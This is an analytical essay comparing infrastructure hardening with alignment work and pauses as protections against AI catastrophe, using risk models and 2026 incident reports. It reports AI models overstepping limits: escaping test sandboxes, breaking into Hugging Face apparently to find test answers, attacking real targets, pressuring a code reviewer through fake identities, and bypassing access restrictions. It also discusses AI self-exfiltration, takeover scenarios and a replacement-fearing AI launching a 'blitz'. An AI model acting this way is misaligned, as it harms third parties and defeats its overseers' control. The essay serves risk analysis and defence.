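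Davidson asked why a misaligned AI wouldn't make a deal with people instead of plotting with other AIs. A single informer could expose the plot. People can also make offers openly and back them with courts and contracts, whereas an AI that is planning to break the law and deceive everyone is not an obviously trustworthy partner. And some AIs might value each additional unit of resources less than the one before, in which case they could prefer a modest share to a risky attempt to seize everything.

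Thane Ruthenis, another participant, thought that any such deal would be fake because people couldn't enforce it or check that the superintelligence was complying, and it would betray them when it no longer needed them. Finnveden favoured making offers to AI systems but doubted that this would reliably prevent a takeover. Even if humanity could save itself by credibly offering a large share of all future resources, Finnveden put the chance that it would do so below 50%.

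He also expected that sufficiently advanced AI systems would eventually accuse one another in ways that people couldn't judge. Davidson thought some evidence might remain easy to understand, such as signs that an AI had tried to copy itself out of its developer's computers. Secure records of what each system had done would help in such a case, so hardening has a small role even here. Davidson came to agree that superintelligent AI systems would become competent enough to make useful deals, but that people might well not. Neither side had much evidence, because nobody has observed superintelligent systems bargaining.

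### Will anyone build the defences in time?

Yudkowsky criticised people rather than AI. He asked where he could find an AI able to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged, and why nobody had built one before the problem appeared. He added that after Covid-19, governments did not even shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest massively in fast defences against the next disease.

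Two examples don't prove a general rule, and banks do spend heavily on security. But banks are attacked constantly and can learn from the attacks that succeed. A society might get no such practice before it first encounters a hostile superintelligence. Kokotajlo accepted that slower AI progress would leave more time to develop and install protective technology, so this objection is weaker if superintelligence is decades away.

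The complaint also applies to slowing AI down, which requires governments to act before a disaster. Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 war games in which participants play out the development of advanced AI. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he says the United States and China agreed to a drastic shutdown in many of these games, though not most. By then it was usually too late, often because a superintelligent AI had already gone rogue.

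### What they want instead

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, recommends a course called Plan A. The United States and China would ban runaway automated AI research and delay superintelligence until about 2040. In the mid-2030s they would hold AI at roughly the level of the best human experts. Huge numbers of these AI systems would then work on alignment, while people checked whether the systems could be trusted.

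Some proposals go further than Plan A. Plan A itself describes a stricter and possibly better alternative, Plan S, which would stop the creation of new models. In *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), Soares calls for the United States, China and other countries to band together to stop superintelligence. He again argued against building it in a March 2026 talk at Harvard, covered in The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026). One critic of Plan A would also restrict the publication of AI research, in case someone discovers a way to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware.

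The possible benefit is very large. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that losing control of AI is more likely than not under present conditions, and put the risk of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%. His team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. If the risk of catastrophe without the plan were 60%, a figure invented for illustration, adopting the plan would remove 45 percentage points of risk. But a campaign that raised the chance of adoption from 10% to 12%, also an invented effect, would lower the overall risk by only 0.9 percentage points. The value of working towards a measure therefore depends on how much the work raises the chance of adoption, as well as on the measure's effect if adopted.

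A pause can also do harm if it collapses, as Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, although he agrees that AI progress will have to slow at some point. Plan A restrains software but lets the world's computing power grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase would make an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. If the pause collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year might therefore take about two weeks, because it would run 5², or 25, times faster. If the pause collapsed in 2040, the explosion would run about 5⁴, or roughly 600, times faster and might take less than a day.

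Davidson points out that this downside matters little to someone who already thinks extinction is 99% likely. But it could make matters much worse for someone who puts the risk at 10% and thinks a shortage of computing power might otherwise have prevented the explosion. He leans towards holding back computing power first.

Plan A also depends on a kind of hardening. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the plan's safety in the 2030s rests mainly on keeping AI systems inside heavily guarded data centres. Network connections to the outside would be so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades, and guards would search visitors for USB drives. Alexander says none of this would hold a true superintelligence, so the plan keeps AI below that level, where the security can still work, until alignment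 is much further along.

### Misuse and weaker AI

Most of these arguments are much weaker when the attacker is a criminal using a widely available model. The criminal did not help design the defences and has no robot army. Defenders can also have better AI, so a six-month lead would help them. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo put loss of control first among five dangers from superintelligence, and misuse by terrorists, criminals and small rogue states last. He is mostly unworried about misuse because he thinks well-funded defenders with better AI can win.

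His main exception is biological weapons, because one terrorist with a good enough pathogen might overwhelm much better-equipped defenders. For misuse in general, he recommends investing heavily in making the world harder to attack. He would also have models refuse dangerous requests, and keep their weights private so that nobody could train the refusals away. Kokotajlo and Buterin therefore want much the same thing on misuse, though Yudkowsky's complaint about timing still applies.

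A misaligned AI might also attack before it becomes superintelligent. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes a "blitz" by a system that is superhuman at hacking but only about as good as people at long-term planning. If it expects its developers to replace it within months, it may prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat. It might attack power, finance and communications at once, or blackmail people for money, hoping to survive in the confusion. Hardening would help much more against this attacker than against a superintelligent one, because it relies on existing weaknesses and can't wait for a better opportunity.

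The essay also observes that a defensive AI would have to obey the law while its opponent could ignore it. A security company's AI might have few legal options outside its clients' computers, and a police AI could act only after a crime and within its own country. The attacker could spread to any server it managed to hack. This makes preparation more valuable, because the owner of a server can legally secure it before an attack.

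A real incident in 2026 had some of the same features, though the AI was not trying to take over anything. During a hacking test, an OpenAI model used several zero-days to escape its test environment and then broke into a separate company, Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and told OpenAI. Kokotajlo sees this as evidence that people already control AI poorly. Better isolation might have stopped the model, but it would not have removed its tendency to cheat. The model seems to have been pursuing only a high score, and Kokotajlo expects later systems, with months-long tasks and larger goals, to misbehave in more ambitious ways.

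## The case for both: how layers of protection multiply

Some people who study catastrophic risk would fund both hardening and work on AI itself. They reason that a disaster must get past several layers of protection before it becomes irreversible, so strengthening any layer makes the worst outcome less likely. Engineers call this defence in depth. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that even prevention that is about 99% reliable is unlikely to contain every failure in a system as complex as a modern society. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls response and resilience necessary, particularly where prevention is difficult, but acknowledges that unknown incidents are hard to prepare for.

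This reasoning would justify spending something on almost any protection. Deciding how much each one deserves takes some arithmetic.

### Three chances to stop a catastrophe

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) describe three layers of defence in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely. Response stops one from becoming global. Resilience, which they define more narrowly than most writers do, keeps a global catastrophe from causing extinction, for instance because some people live in isolation or have years of stored food.

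For a given danger over a given period, they write the probability of extinction as

p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the danger causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that this catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the probability that the global catastrophe then leads to extinction. If c is 20%, g is 50% and e is 10%, then p is 1%.

Halving any of the three factors halves p, so proportional changes matter more than percentage points. In this example, cutting e from 10% to 5% halves the risk of extinction, while cutting g by the same five points, from 50% to 45%, lowers it by only a tenth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise asking which factor could be halved the most times with the money available.

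A factor close to 100% is usually a poor target, because reducing it to 50% may be much harder than halving a small one. Their example is a large asteroid. People could scan the sky for it and deflect it, and they could secure food production in case it hits. But if it did hit, the damage would almost certainly be global, so g is nearly 100% and money spent on lowering it would be wasted.

Disagreements about superintelligence are partly about which factors resemble the asteroid's g. Kokotajlo expects humanity to lose to a misaligned superintelligence that has already won the trust of its government. He would put g near 100% for that attacker, which makes hardening look like a poor use of effort, while Buterin thinks defenders could get it well below that. The rule can also count against prevention, since someone who thinks companies are almost certain to build a misaligned superintelligence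 should expect c to be hard to halve too. Shelters and food stores may also help less against a superintelligence than against an asteroid because, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe, an agent deliberately trying to reach everyone can anticipate how people plan to survive.

Hardening mostly lowers c and g. Keeping an intruder out of a power company can prevent the catastrophe, and separating the company's networks can stop a local disaster from spreading. Alignment also lowers c.

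Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend splitting a large budget across all three layers, because the cheap improvements in any one layer run out. Suppose the first halving of c costs $10 million and the second costs $20 million, while the first halving of e costs $15 million. A donor with $10 million should spend it all on c. A donor with $25 million should halve both, which cuts the risk to a quarter. A small charity could therefore spend all its money on alignment and, without contradicting itself, urge governments to fund hardening too.

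Their analysis leaves out interactions between the layers, as they acknowledge. For example, traffic restrictions during a pandemic slow the disease but might also slow research into a treatment.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes how secure supplies of food and medicine would make leaders more willing to act against an AI system that has escaped human control. To stop it, a government might have to shut down computer networks, or even electricity, over a large area, and leaders will hesitate if they expect people to starve as a result. Spending that seems to lower only e could therefore lower g as well.

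### Protections that fail together

The multiplication in p = c × g × e is correct by definition, because g and e are the chances of failure given that the earlier layers have failed. People go wrong when they instead multiply the layers' ordinary failure rates, which is valid only if the layers fail independently.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time, where any one working is enough to prevent disaster. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If the techniques always fail in the same conditions, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so using ten is no safer than using one.

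Even a small chance of a shared failure can undo most of the benefit. If there is a 1% chance that one event disables all ten techniques at once, the total risk is at least 1%, a hundred million times the figure for independent failures. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a real example of one event weakening protection elsewhere. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway. Airports normally keep taxiing planes away from those taking off, but this one couldn't because a terrorist attack at another airport had diverted so much traffic to it.

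Dung and Mai compared seven ways of aligning AI and tentatively concluded that many of them share ways of failing. One is that developers may be unwilling to accept the extra cost or weaker performance that safety requires. Another is a sudden jump in AI capability beyond the level at which a technique works. They argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different conditions from those already in use, even if it fails more often. Suppose the existing protection fails 10% of the time. Adding one that fails in exactly the same cases leaves the risk at 10%, while adding one that fails half the time, but independently, cuts it to 5%.

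This is one of the better arguments for hardening. A water utility can disconnect its pumps from the internet even if an AI developer won't pay for safety, so this protection doesn't share the first weakness. It may share the second, because a sudden jump in capability could defeat both an alignment technique and a utility's security. The overlap would be worse if the utility relied on security software written by the same AI it was guarding against. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states more generally that extra layers help only if they address the relevant ways of failing and avoid unnecessary shared weaknesses.

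### A model of what hardening adds

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* does not separate attacks that use computers from attacks that don't, so its formula can't show how much hardening would help. A slightly more detailed model can. The one below illustrates how, but all its inputs are invented.

Let h be the probability that a dangerous AI system, or a person using one, makes a serious attempt at something catastrophic, and let v be the probability that such an attempt succeeds. The risk of catastrophe is h times v, so if h is 20% and v is 50%, the risk is 10%. In 1,000 possible futures, there would be an attempt in 200 and a catastrophe in 100.

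Hardening lowers v. How far it does so depends on three more quantities:

- f is the share of otherwise successful attempts that rely on breaking into computers.
- r is the share of those attempts that hardening blocks.
- s is the chance that a blocked attacker then succeeds by another route.

The proportional reduction in risk is f × r × (1 − s).

In a cautious case, f is 0.5, r is 0.4 and s is 0.5. Of the 100 catastrophes, 50 rely on a break-in. Hardening blocks 20 of those break-ins, but in 10 of the 20 cases the attacker finds another way. Hardening therefore prevents 10 catastrophes, and the risk falls from 10% to 9%.

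In a more favourable case, f is 0.8, r is 0.7 and s is 0.2. Then 80 catastrophes rely on a break-in and hardening blocks 56 of them, but in about 11 of those 56 the attacker succeeds another way. Hardening therefore prevents about 45 catastrophes and lowers the risk to about 5.5%. Halving h instead would lower it to 5%, whatever the values of f, r and s.

| Measure | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
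| Hardening, cautious case | 9% |
| Hardening, favourable case | 5.5% |
| Halving h | 5% |
| Halving h and hardening, cautious case | 4.5% |
| Halving h and hardening, favourable case | 2.8% |

In the cautious case, even blocking every break-in would lower the risk only to 7.5%, because half of the catastrophes never involved a break-in and half of the blocked attackers would succeed by another route. Closing those other routes would make the same computer security twice as useful. With s at zero and r still at 0.4, the risk would fall to 8% instead of 9%.

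The table also shows that each kind of work makes the other less valuable in absolute terms. Cautious hardening removes one percentage point when h is 20%, but only half a point once alignment or better safeguards have halved h. Hardening is a hedge because it is worth most if work on AI itself goes badly.

Those may also be the futures where hardening works worst. A single average for f, r and s hides this. Suppose a superintelligence would cause 80 of the 100 catastrophes and weaker attackers the other 20. If hardening prevents 2% of the first group and 45% of the second, it prevents about 11 catastrophes in all, and the risk is still about 9%. Someone who tested hardening only against ordinary hackers might conclude that the favourable case holds when the truth is close to the cautious one. Gruetzemacher warns policymakers about much the same mistake, calling it unacceptable to design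 these protections with only human attackers in mind.

So far the model assumes that hardening doesn't affect whether anyone attempts an attack. If it also discouraged a tenth of attempts, h would fall from 20% to 18%, and the 9% risk in the cautious case would become 8.1%. Deterrence would nearly double the benefit, from 1 percentage point to 1.9.

Gruetzemacher, like Buterin, thinks hardening could deter a hostile AI. He proposes controls based on physical and mathematical limits that intelligence can't overcome, such as a manual shutdown for large power systems that no hacker can bypass. Restarting the systems would take two people on site. An AI facing such controls would have to rely more on persuading people, which may fail or give it away. He says the threat of a shutdown deters only if it is credible. Deterrence doesn't apply when people lose control gradually or by accident, because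 no adversary is weighing its chances. It also wouldn't stop the AI discussed earlier that expects its developers to replace it and has little to lose.

### What each reduction costs

In the cautious case, hardening removes one percentage point of risk and halving h removes five, so halving h is the better buy unless it costs more than five times as much. In the favourable case, hardening removes about 4.5 points, so halving h is the better buy only if it costs less than about 1.1 times as much. The better buy can therefore change even if the danger from AI stays the same.

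As with Plan A, the chance that the work succeeds matters. A research programme with a 10% chance of halving h removes half a point on average. Cautious hardening would remove more if it were certain to work, but few hardening programmes are.

Gruetzemacher also expects hardening to be easier to agree on than a pause in AI development. That is plausible for ordinary measures such as backup power, but less so for his more ambitious ones. For example, he proposes a built-in hardware check that would stop every autonomous robot from working unless human-controlled infrastructure regularly renewed its permission. Manufacturers in many countries would have to agree to that. He acknowledges that it's unclear which organisations could manage such an effort, and that many of the measures may achieve little unless countries adopt them widely.

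Mengesha thinks prevention still dominates calculations of how to reduce existential risk (the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). But because work on AI policy has concentrated on prevention, he argues that extra effort may now achieve more if it goes into preparing for failure. He also explains that companies neglect such preparation because the benefits spread across society, while the costs fall on whoever has to slow down or keep spare capacity.

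The available spending figures only partly support him. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes known investment in resilience as small beside investment in AI. The UK government's AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million in grants for protecting societal systems, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation has pledged far more, $25 billion, but resilience is only one of the causes it covers. These comparisons suggest that society spends little on resilience relative to the size of the AI industry, but they don't show that it spends too little relative to alignment, which also receives far less money than AI development.

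### When the attacker responds

Security analysts have argued for years about multiplying risks in this way. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security used the formula "risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence" to decide which infrastructure to protect from terrorists. Threat was the probability of an attack, vulnerability was the probability that it would succeed, and consequence was the damage it would do.

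Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the formula ignores correlations among its terms and cannot show how best to divide a defensive budget. His deeper objection was that intelligent attackers adapt, so changing the vulnerability of one target can change the threat to all the others. Reinforcing a town's buildings does not make an earthquake less likely, but a terrorist who sees guards at one bridge may choose another.

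*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example in which this reverses the best decision. A terrorist must choose between attack A, with a 30% chance of success, and attack B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, cutting the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the deaths from each to 200,000.

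If the terrorist picks B, heavy protection against B saves 540,000 lives on average, and light protection against both A and B saves 480,000. If the terrorist can find out in advance whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't, heavy protection against B still saves 540,000 lives, but light protection against both saves 576,000. The defender should split the budget because the terrorist may learn something the defender doesn't know.

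Records of past attacks can mislead defenders as well. Brown and Cox invented these figures to show how:

| Attackers | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works better than A for both groups, but A looks more dangerous in the bottom row because skilled attackers have mostly used it. A defender who sees only that row will conclude that A is the greater weakness and protect against it. If that pushes everyone towards B, the success rate roughly doubles within each group. This is a serious worry for anyone who estimates the danger from AI using the history of human hacking, since a capable AI might prefer routes that skilled people have rarely tried.

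Deterrence is also more complicated than a 10% cut in h. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who waits until the chance of success reaches some chosen level. Better defences would make this attacker strike less often, but the remaining attacks would still be likely to succeed. Against an AI that grows stronger as it waits, hardening may only delay an attack, though people could use that time to work on alignment.

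The US National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a sensible way to think about risk. It found that multiplying the three works well for floods and earthquakes, where analysts have long records to check their models against, but is inadequate for calculating terrorism risk, because the three terms affect one another.

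The council also criticised false precision. In one demonstration with hypothetical data for part of Chicago, officials reported that hardening had produced a "31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability". The council could not tell what had fallen by 31%, and pointed out that an error of 20% in the underlying scores could have reversed the result. The same caution applies to the 9% and 5.5% in the model above, which are useful for seeing how much depends on each assumption but aren't forecasts.

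Cox instead proposes working out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then choosing the defence that leaves the attacker with the worst options. The model above allows for the attacker's response only crudely, through the fixed number s. Suppose instead that an attacker can try only one route and knows the odds. Hacking has a 50% chance of success, and some other route, such as persuading officials to hand over control, has a 40% chance. The attacker chooses hacking, and with h at 20% the risk is again 10%.

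If hardening halves the chance that hacking succeeds, to 25%, the attacker switches to persuasion and the risk falls only to 8%. Further computer security then doesn't reduce the risk. Halving the chance that persuasion succeeds, without any hardening, doesn't reduce it either, because the attacker would hack anyway. Doing both cuts the risk to 5%. Halving h instead also cuts it to 5%, whichever route the attacker prefers. The value of hardening therefore depends heavily on how good the attacker's other options are and whether anyone is working to block them.

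## How much of the danger passes through computer networks

People who disagree about hardening often picture different disasters. Computer security will seem very important to someone who imagines an AI switching off the power grid, but hardly relevant to someone who imagines a government putting an AI in charge of its army. Dangerous AI could lead to catastrophe by at least seven routes, and some depend much more than others on a break-in, meaning unauthorized access to a computer.

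| Route | Is a break-in needed? | How it could happen without one |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling power, water or finance | Essential for most remote attacks | The attacker already has a login, or sabotages equipment in person |
| Stealing a model's weights | Helpful | An employee copies the files |
| An AI copying itself or seizing computing power | Helpful | The AI rents computers or persuades someone to run a copy |
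| Taking over weapons | Essential while people keep AI out of command | An army gives the AI command |
| Biological attack | Helpful | People do the laboratory work themselves |
| Persuasion | Unnecessary | The AI talks to people through ordinary channels |
| Power that people hand over willingly | Unnecessary | Companies and governments let AI make their decisions |

A single plan could use several of these routes. For example, thieves could steal a model's weights, strip out its safeguards and use it to plan a biological attack. If they had no other way to get such a capable model, their plan would depend on a break-in even though its last step involved no hacking. Securing a handful of AI companies might therefore prevent more of the worst harm than securing thousands of utilities. That advantage disappears once anyone can download an equally capable model.

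Hardening can also help a little against an AI that doesn't need to break in. In an assessment of its own models, Anthropic considers an AI that misuses the access it already has inside an organisation, for example by altering the results of AI safety research. Fixing security flaws would not stop it, but giving it fewer permissions might.

### Weapons made of software

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, describe a danger that passes almost entirely through networks. It comes from AI agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks for a state without human supervision. They knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed such an agent, but they argued that AI tools could already handle most stages of an attack and that the main missing part was a program that could reliably decide what to do next.

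AI has since come closer to supplying that part. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, describes a model that can find unknown flaws and develop exploits for many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access.

Dubber and Lazar expect states to aim such agents at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening civilian deaths is a powerful way to coerce. A small country might also want an agent that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys its government. Fear of falling behind could lead states to deploy these weapons before testing them properly.

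Dubber and Lazar expect a catastrophe mainly because software can copy itself. A drone that escapes human control soon runs out of fuel or ammunition, but a cyber agent could spread copies across the world, or split one model among many machines, and replace whatever defenders deleted. They think removing it completely could require rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications. They concede that a model scattered over distant computers would run slowly and have trouble coordinating its parts, but they expect well-funded states to solve these problems within a few years.

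They also answer three objections:

- Some critics say that autonomous agents are too fragile and would soon get stuck. Dubber and Lazar reply that computer networks are easier to interpret than a battlefield because traffic follows strict formats. Two self-spreading programs of 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, did more than $14 billion of damage between them with no ability to adapt.
- Others say that defenders would notice such large files moving around. But thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from companies without prompt detection, and an agent could keep full copies on only a few neglected machines.
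- A treaty might ban the weapons. Dubber and Lazar doubt it would hold, because cyber weapons are cheap and easy to deny, and a state that reveals one to inspectors makes it useless.

The case for persistence is stronger than the case for mass death. Dubber and Lazar place the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people, at the lower end of what they call catastrophic. That is far below death on a global scale, and they don't explain how repeated outages would kill hundreds of millions. Still, if they are right that a ban would fail, hardening has unusually few substitutes as a defense against this danger. Much of what they recommend is familiar security work, such as separating networks and keeping manual controls, but they also recommend new ways to detect and disable hostile agents.

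### What former officials fear

In February 2026 seven former officials and security experts described their worst fears for Axios' *The Big One*. Leon Panetta, a former US defence secretary, worried that attackers would use AI to cut the power and disable the backup systems. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, suggested that a state might already be inside an enemy's food or water systems and accidentally cause an outage by losing control of its AI agent.

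Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, expected a major attack to hit a few targets or one industry, because he thought it would make no sense to use up the best offensive tools on everything at once. His reasoning applies better to states, which want to keep some tools for later, than to an AI that can easily make new tools, or one that expects its developers to shut it down and so has no reason to save anything.

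The experts tended to think that accidental escalation was at least as likely as a deliberate attack. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, described AI systems carrying out cyberattacks and detecting them, then reporting to a person who must decide whether to push "the Big Red Button". Dubber and Lazar note that nuclear-armed states have indicated that they want to keep AI out of launch decisions. An AI could still mislead the person who decides, so a minor intrusion could start a war. Hardening would reduce the number of intrusions, but a false alarm could also start a war without any intrusion.

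*How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, by Andrew Faulhaber of the Washington think tank CSIS, begins with a broader attack than the one Mandia expects. In its 2030 scenario, electricity, banking, flights and telephones fail together, and hospitals are running out of backup power. The failures make each other worse because most other services need electricity, and the people trying to restore it need to communicate. Faulhaber recommends an operations centre where officials can meet in person. He also points out that CISA, the agency meant to coordinate the response, lacks clear authority to direct the rest of the government.

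The interviews and the scenario can't establish how likely these events are. Axios asked people what worried them most, and their answers help identify possible routes to harm but are a poor basis for estimating probabilities.

### The worst attacks so far

Real cyberattacks have been much less severe. According to the AI safety training organisation BlueDot, NotPetya stopped Maersk, which handles about a fifth of the world's shipping, for a week. The attack was costly, but the ships and ports were intact when the computers came back.

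Attacks on Ukraine's power grid had shorter effects. In December 2015 attackers cut power to more than 200,000 customers for up to six hours, and a year later they blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Workers restored power largely by operating the equipment by hand. BlueDot says the intruders in one attack spent more than six months preparing inside the network for a strike that lasted 30 minutes.

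*The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its opening cyberattacks on communications and energy were limited and Ukraine recovered quickly. Russian hackers then mostly gathered intelligence to support missile and drone attacks. Since Russia had strong reason to cause more disruption, this is fairly strong evidence that human hackers, even state-backed ones, struggle to keep a country's essential services down.

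Bahrami and colleagues think AI could change this, because they attribute the poor results to limits on how many targets a human team can study, how many exploits it can write and how many operations it can run at once. They propose comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery.

Outages accumulate when attackers disable equipment faster than engineers can repair it. Suppose engineers can restore 10 substations a day. If attackers disable 8 a day, the engineers keep up and each outage is short. If attackers disable 12 a day, the backlog grows by 2 a day and reaches 60 after 30 days. A 50% increase in the rate of attack has turned short outages into a lasting blackout. Past attacks may therefore be a poor guide to what happens once attackers outpace repairs.

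The example assumes that attackers can keep finding ways in and that engineers don't improve. But engineers could disconnect a substation from the network and run it by hand, which would protect it from a second remote attack. Bahrami and colleagues are right that short outages in the past don't guarantee short ones in future, but AI may speed up repairs as well as attacks.

### Could AI kill everyone?

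A regional blackout is far less severe than human extinction. In a 2025 study, a team at RAND, an American research organisation, examined whether AI could wipe out humanity if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it using three familiar dangers.

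The team expected some people to survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter even if an AI fired all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads. It considered disease a more plausible cause of extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. But the team concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves.

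Ordinary global warming would also leave survivors. However, some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI could succeed by any of these means only if it adopted extinction as a goal, gained control of the necessary physical systems, hid what it was doing and persuaded people to help it, and kept operating after society collapsed.

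Hacking is not on the list, though it could help with the second item. An AI might break into a chemical plant's control system, or it might get someone to buy the plant. Hardening would prevent the catastrophe only if the AI had no alternative to hacking. Vermeer mostly recommends measures against the physical dangers themselves: fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the heat-trapping chemicals and better pandemic surveillance. He also supports AI safety research.

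The study concerns only extinction, so it doesn't settle the wider question of AI catastrophe, which includes a nuclear winter that kills billions or permanent AI rule over billions of survivors. Demski's objection to Buterin also applies, because a superintelligence might choose a method that the RAND team never considered. The study is more useful for identifying what an attacker needs than for setting an upper limit on the danger.

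### AI agents that acted outside their instructions

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven AI models could attack simulated networks. In ten of the 122 runs described in AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine of its 43 runs.

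In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used several fake identities to pressure the person who reviewed changes. The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve by permitted means.

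The AI in this incident attacked strangers while trying to finish a test, which shows that an AI can do this without wanting to take over the world. AISI cautioned that it could not say how common such behaviour would be elsewhere, or exactly when the agent understood that its targets were real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined that question in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the test in simulation. The model often concluded that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. So a simple mistake about what was real explains only part of the behaviour. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

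Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models got into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's statement about the first three cases, reported by Cybersecurity Dive, the models never copied themselves out or deliberately tried to escape, and they used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Ordinary hardening would probably have stopped these techniques.

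Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as severe. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because an earlier search had missed one of the four cases and Claude itself did much of the reading.

Some later cases came from everyday work inside Anthropic as well as from tests. The company's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude using a basic flaw to run commands on a server, getting around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies, though Anthropic considered the impact minimal. Fixing flaws would have prevented some of this, but if anyone could submit the form, Claude could misuse it without exploiting a flaw.

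An OpenAI research model gained limited internet access in September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the model was supposed to search a stored copy of the web during training, but found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that the model could not get online and that monitoring would catch it if it did. The company stopped the run, then paused other training and testing of its most capable models while it checked its fix for the gap. The incident is good evidence that a leading developer's containment can fail, but not that the model wanted to copy itself or stay free.

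A developer's own computers are also among the first that a misaligned AI would encounter. In the Hugging Face incident earlier in the year, OpenAI's models also compromised part of OpenAI's internal research systems, according to the company's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Better security on developers' computers would protect against both weight theft and self-copying.

These incidents don't show what share of the total danger passes through networks. Most happened during hacking tests, and the AI systems involved could act on the world only through a computer, so their use of networks is unsurprising.

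### Persuasion and power given away

The agent in AISI's test combined hacking with persuasion, and an attacker blocked by good security might rely on persuasion alone. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and raised real donations nearly three times as effectively as professional canvassers. This makes it unwise to assume that a blocked hacker would give up. It doesn't show that persuasion could replace hacking in a serious attack, because getting someone to give to charity is much easier than getting an engineer to hand over a power grid.

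An AI could also approach a very large number of people. If each had a 0.1% chance of agreeing to help, and their decisions were independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 people agreed would be about 63%. But if each person also had a 1% chance of reporting the approach, and a single report ended the plot, the AI's chance of finding a helper first would be only about 9%. This is because each person would be ten times as likely to report the approach as to agree. These probabilities are invented, but they show why making suspicious approaches easy to report could matter more than making every employee impossible to fool.

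Hardening can limit what a successful persuader gains. For example, if opening the valves takes two employees, persuading one isn't enough. Hardening does much less when the people in charge choose to give an AI control, as in Bernardi and colleagues' example of decisions passing gradually to AI. According to Dubber and Lazar, Kulveit and colleagues call this "gradual disempowerment" and think it more likely than a sudden loss of control to a superintelligence.

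Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, address the loss of human control in *People must remain in control of the future*, which the company published in November 2026. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits would reduce the danger itself, and would apply whether an AI gained power by hacking, by persuasion or with its owners' approval.

### Measuring the share

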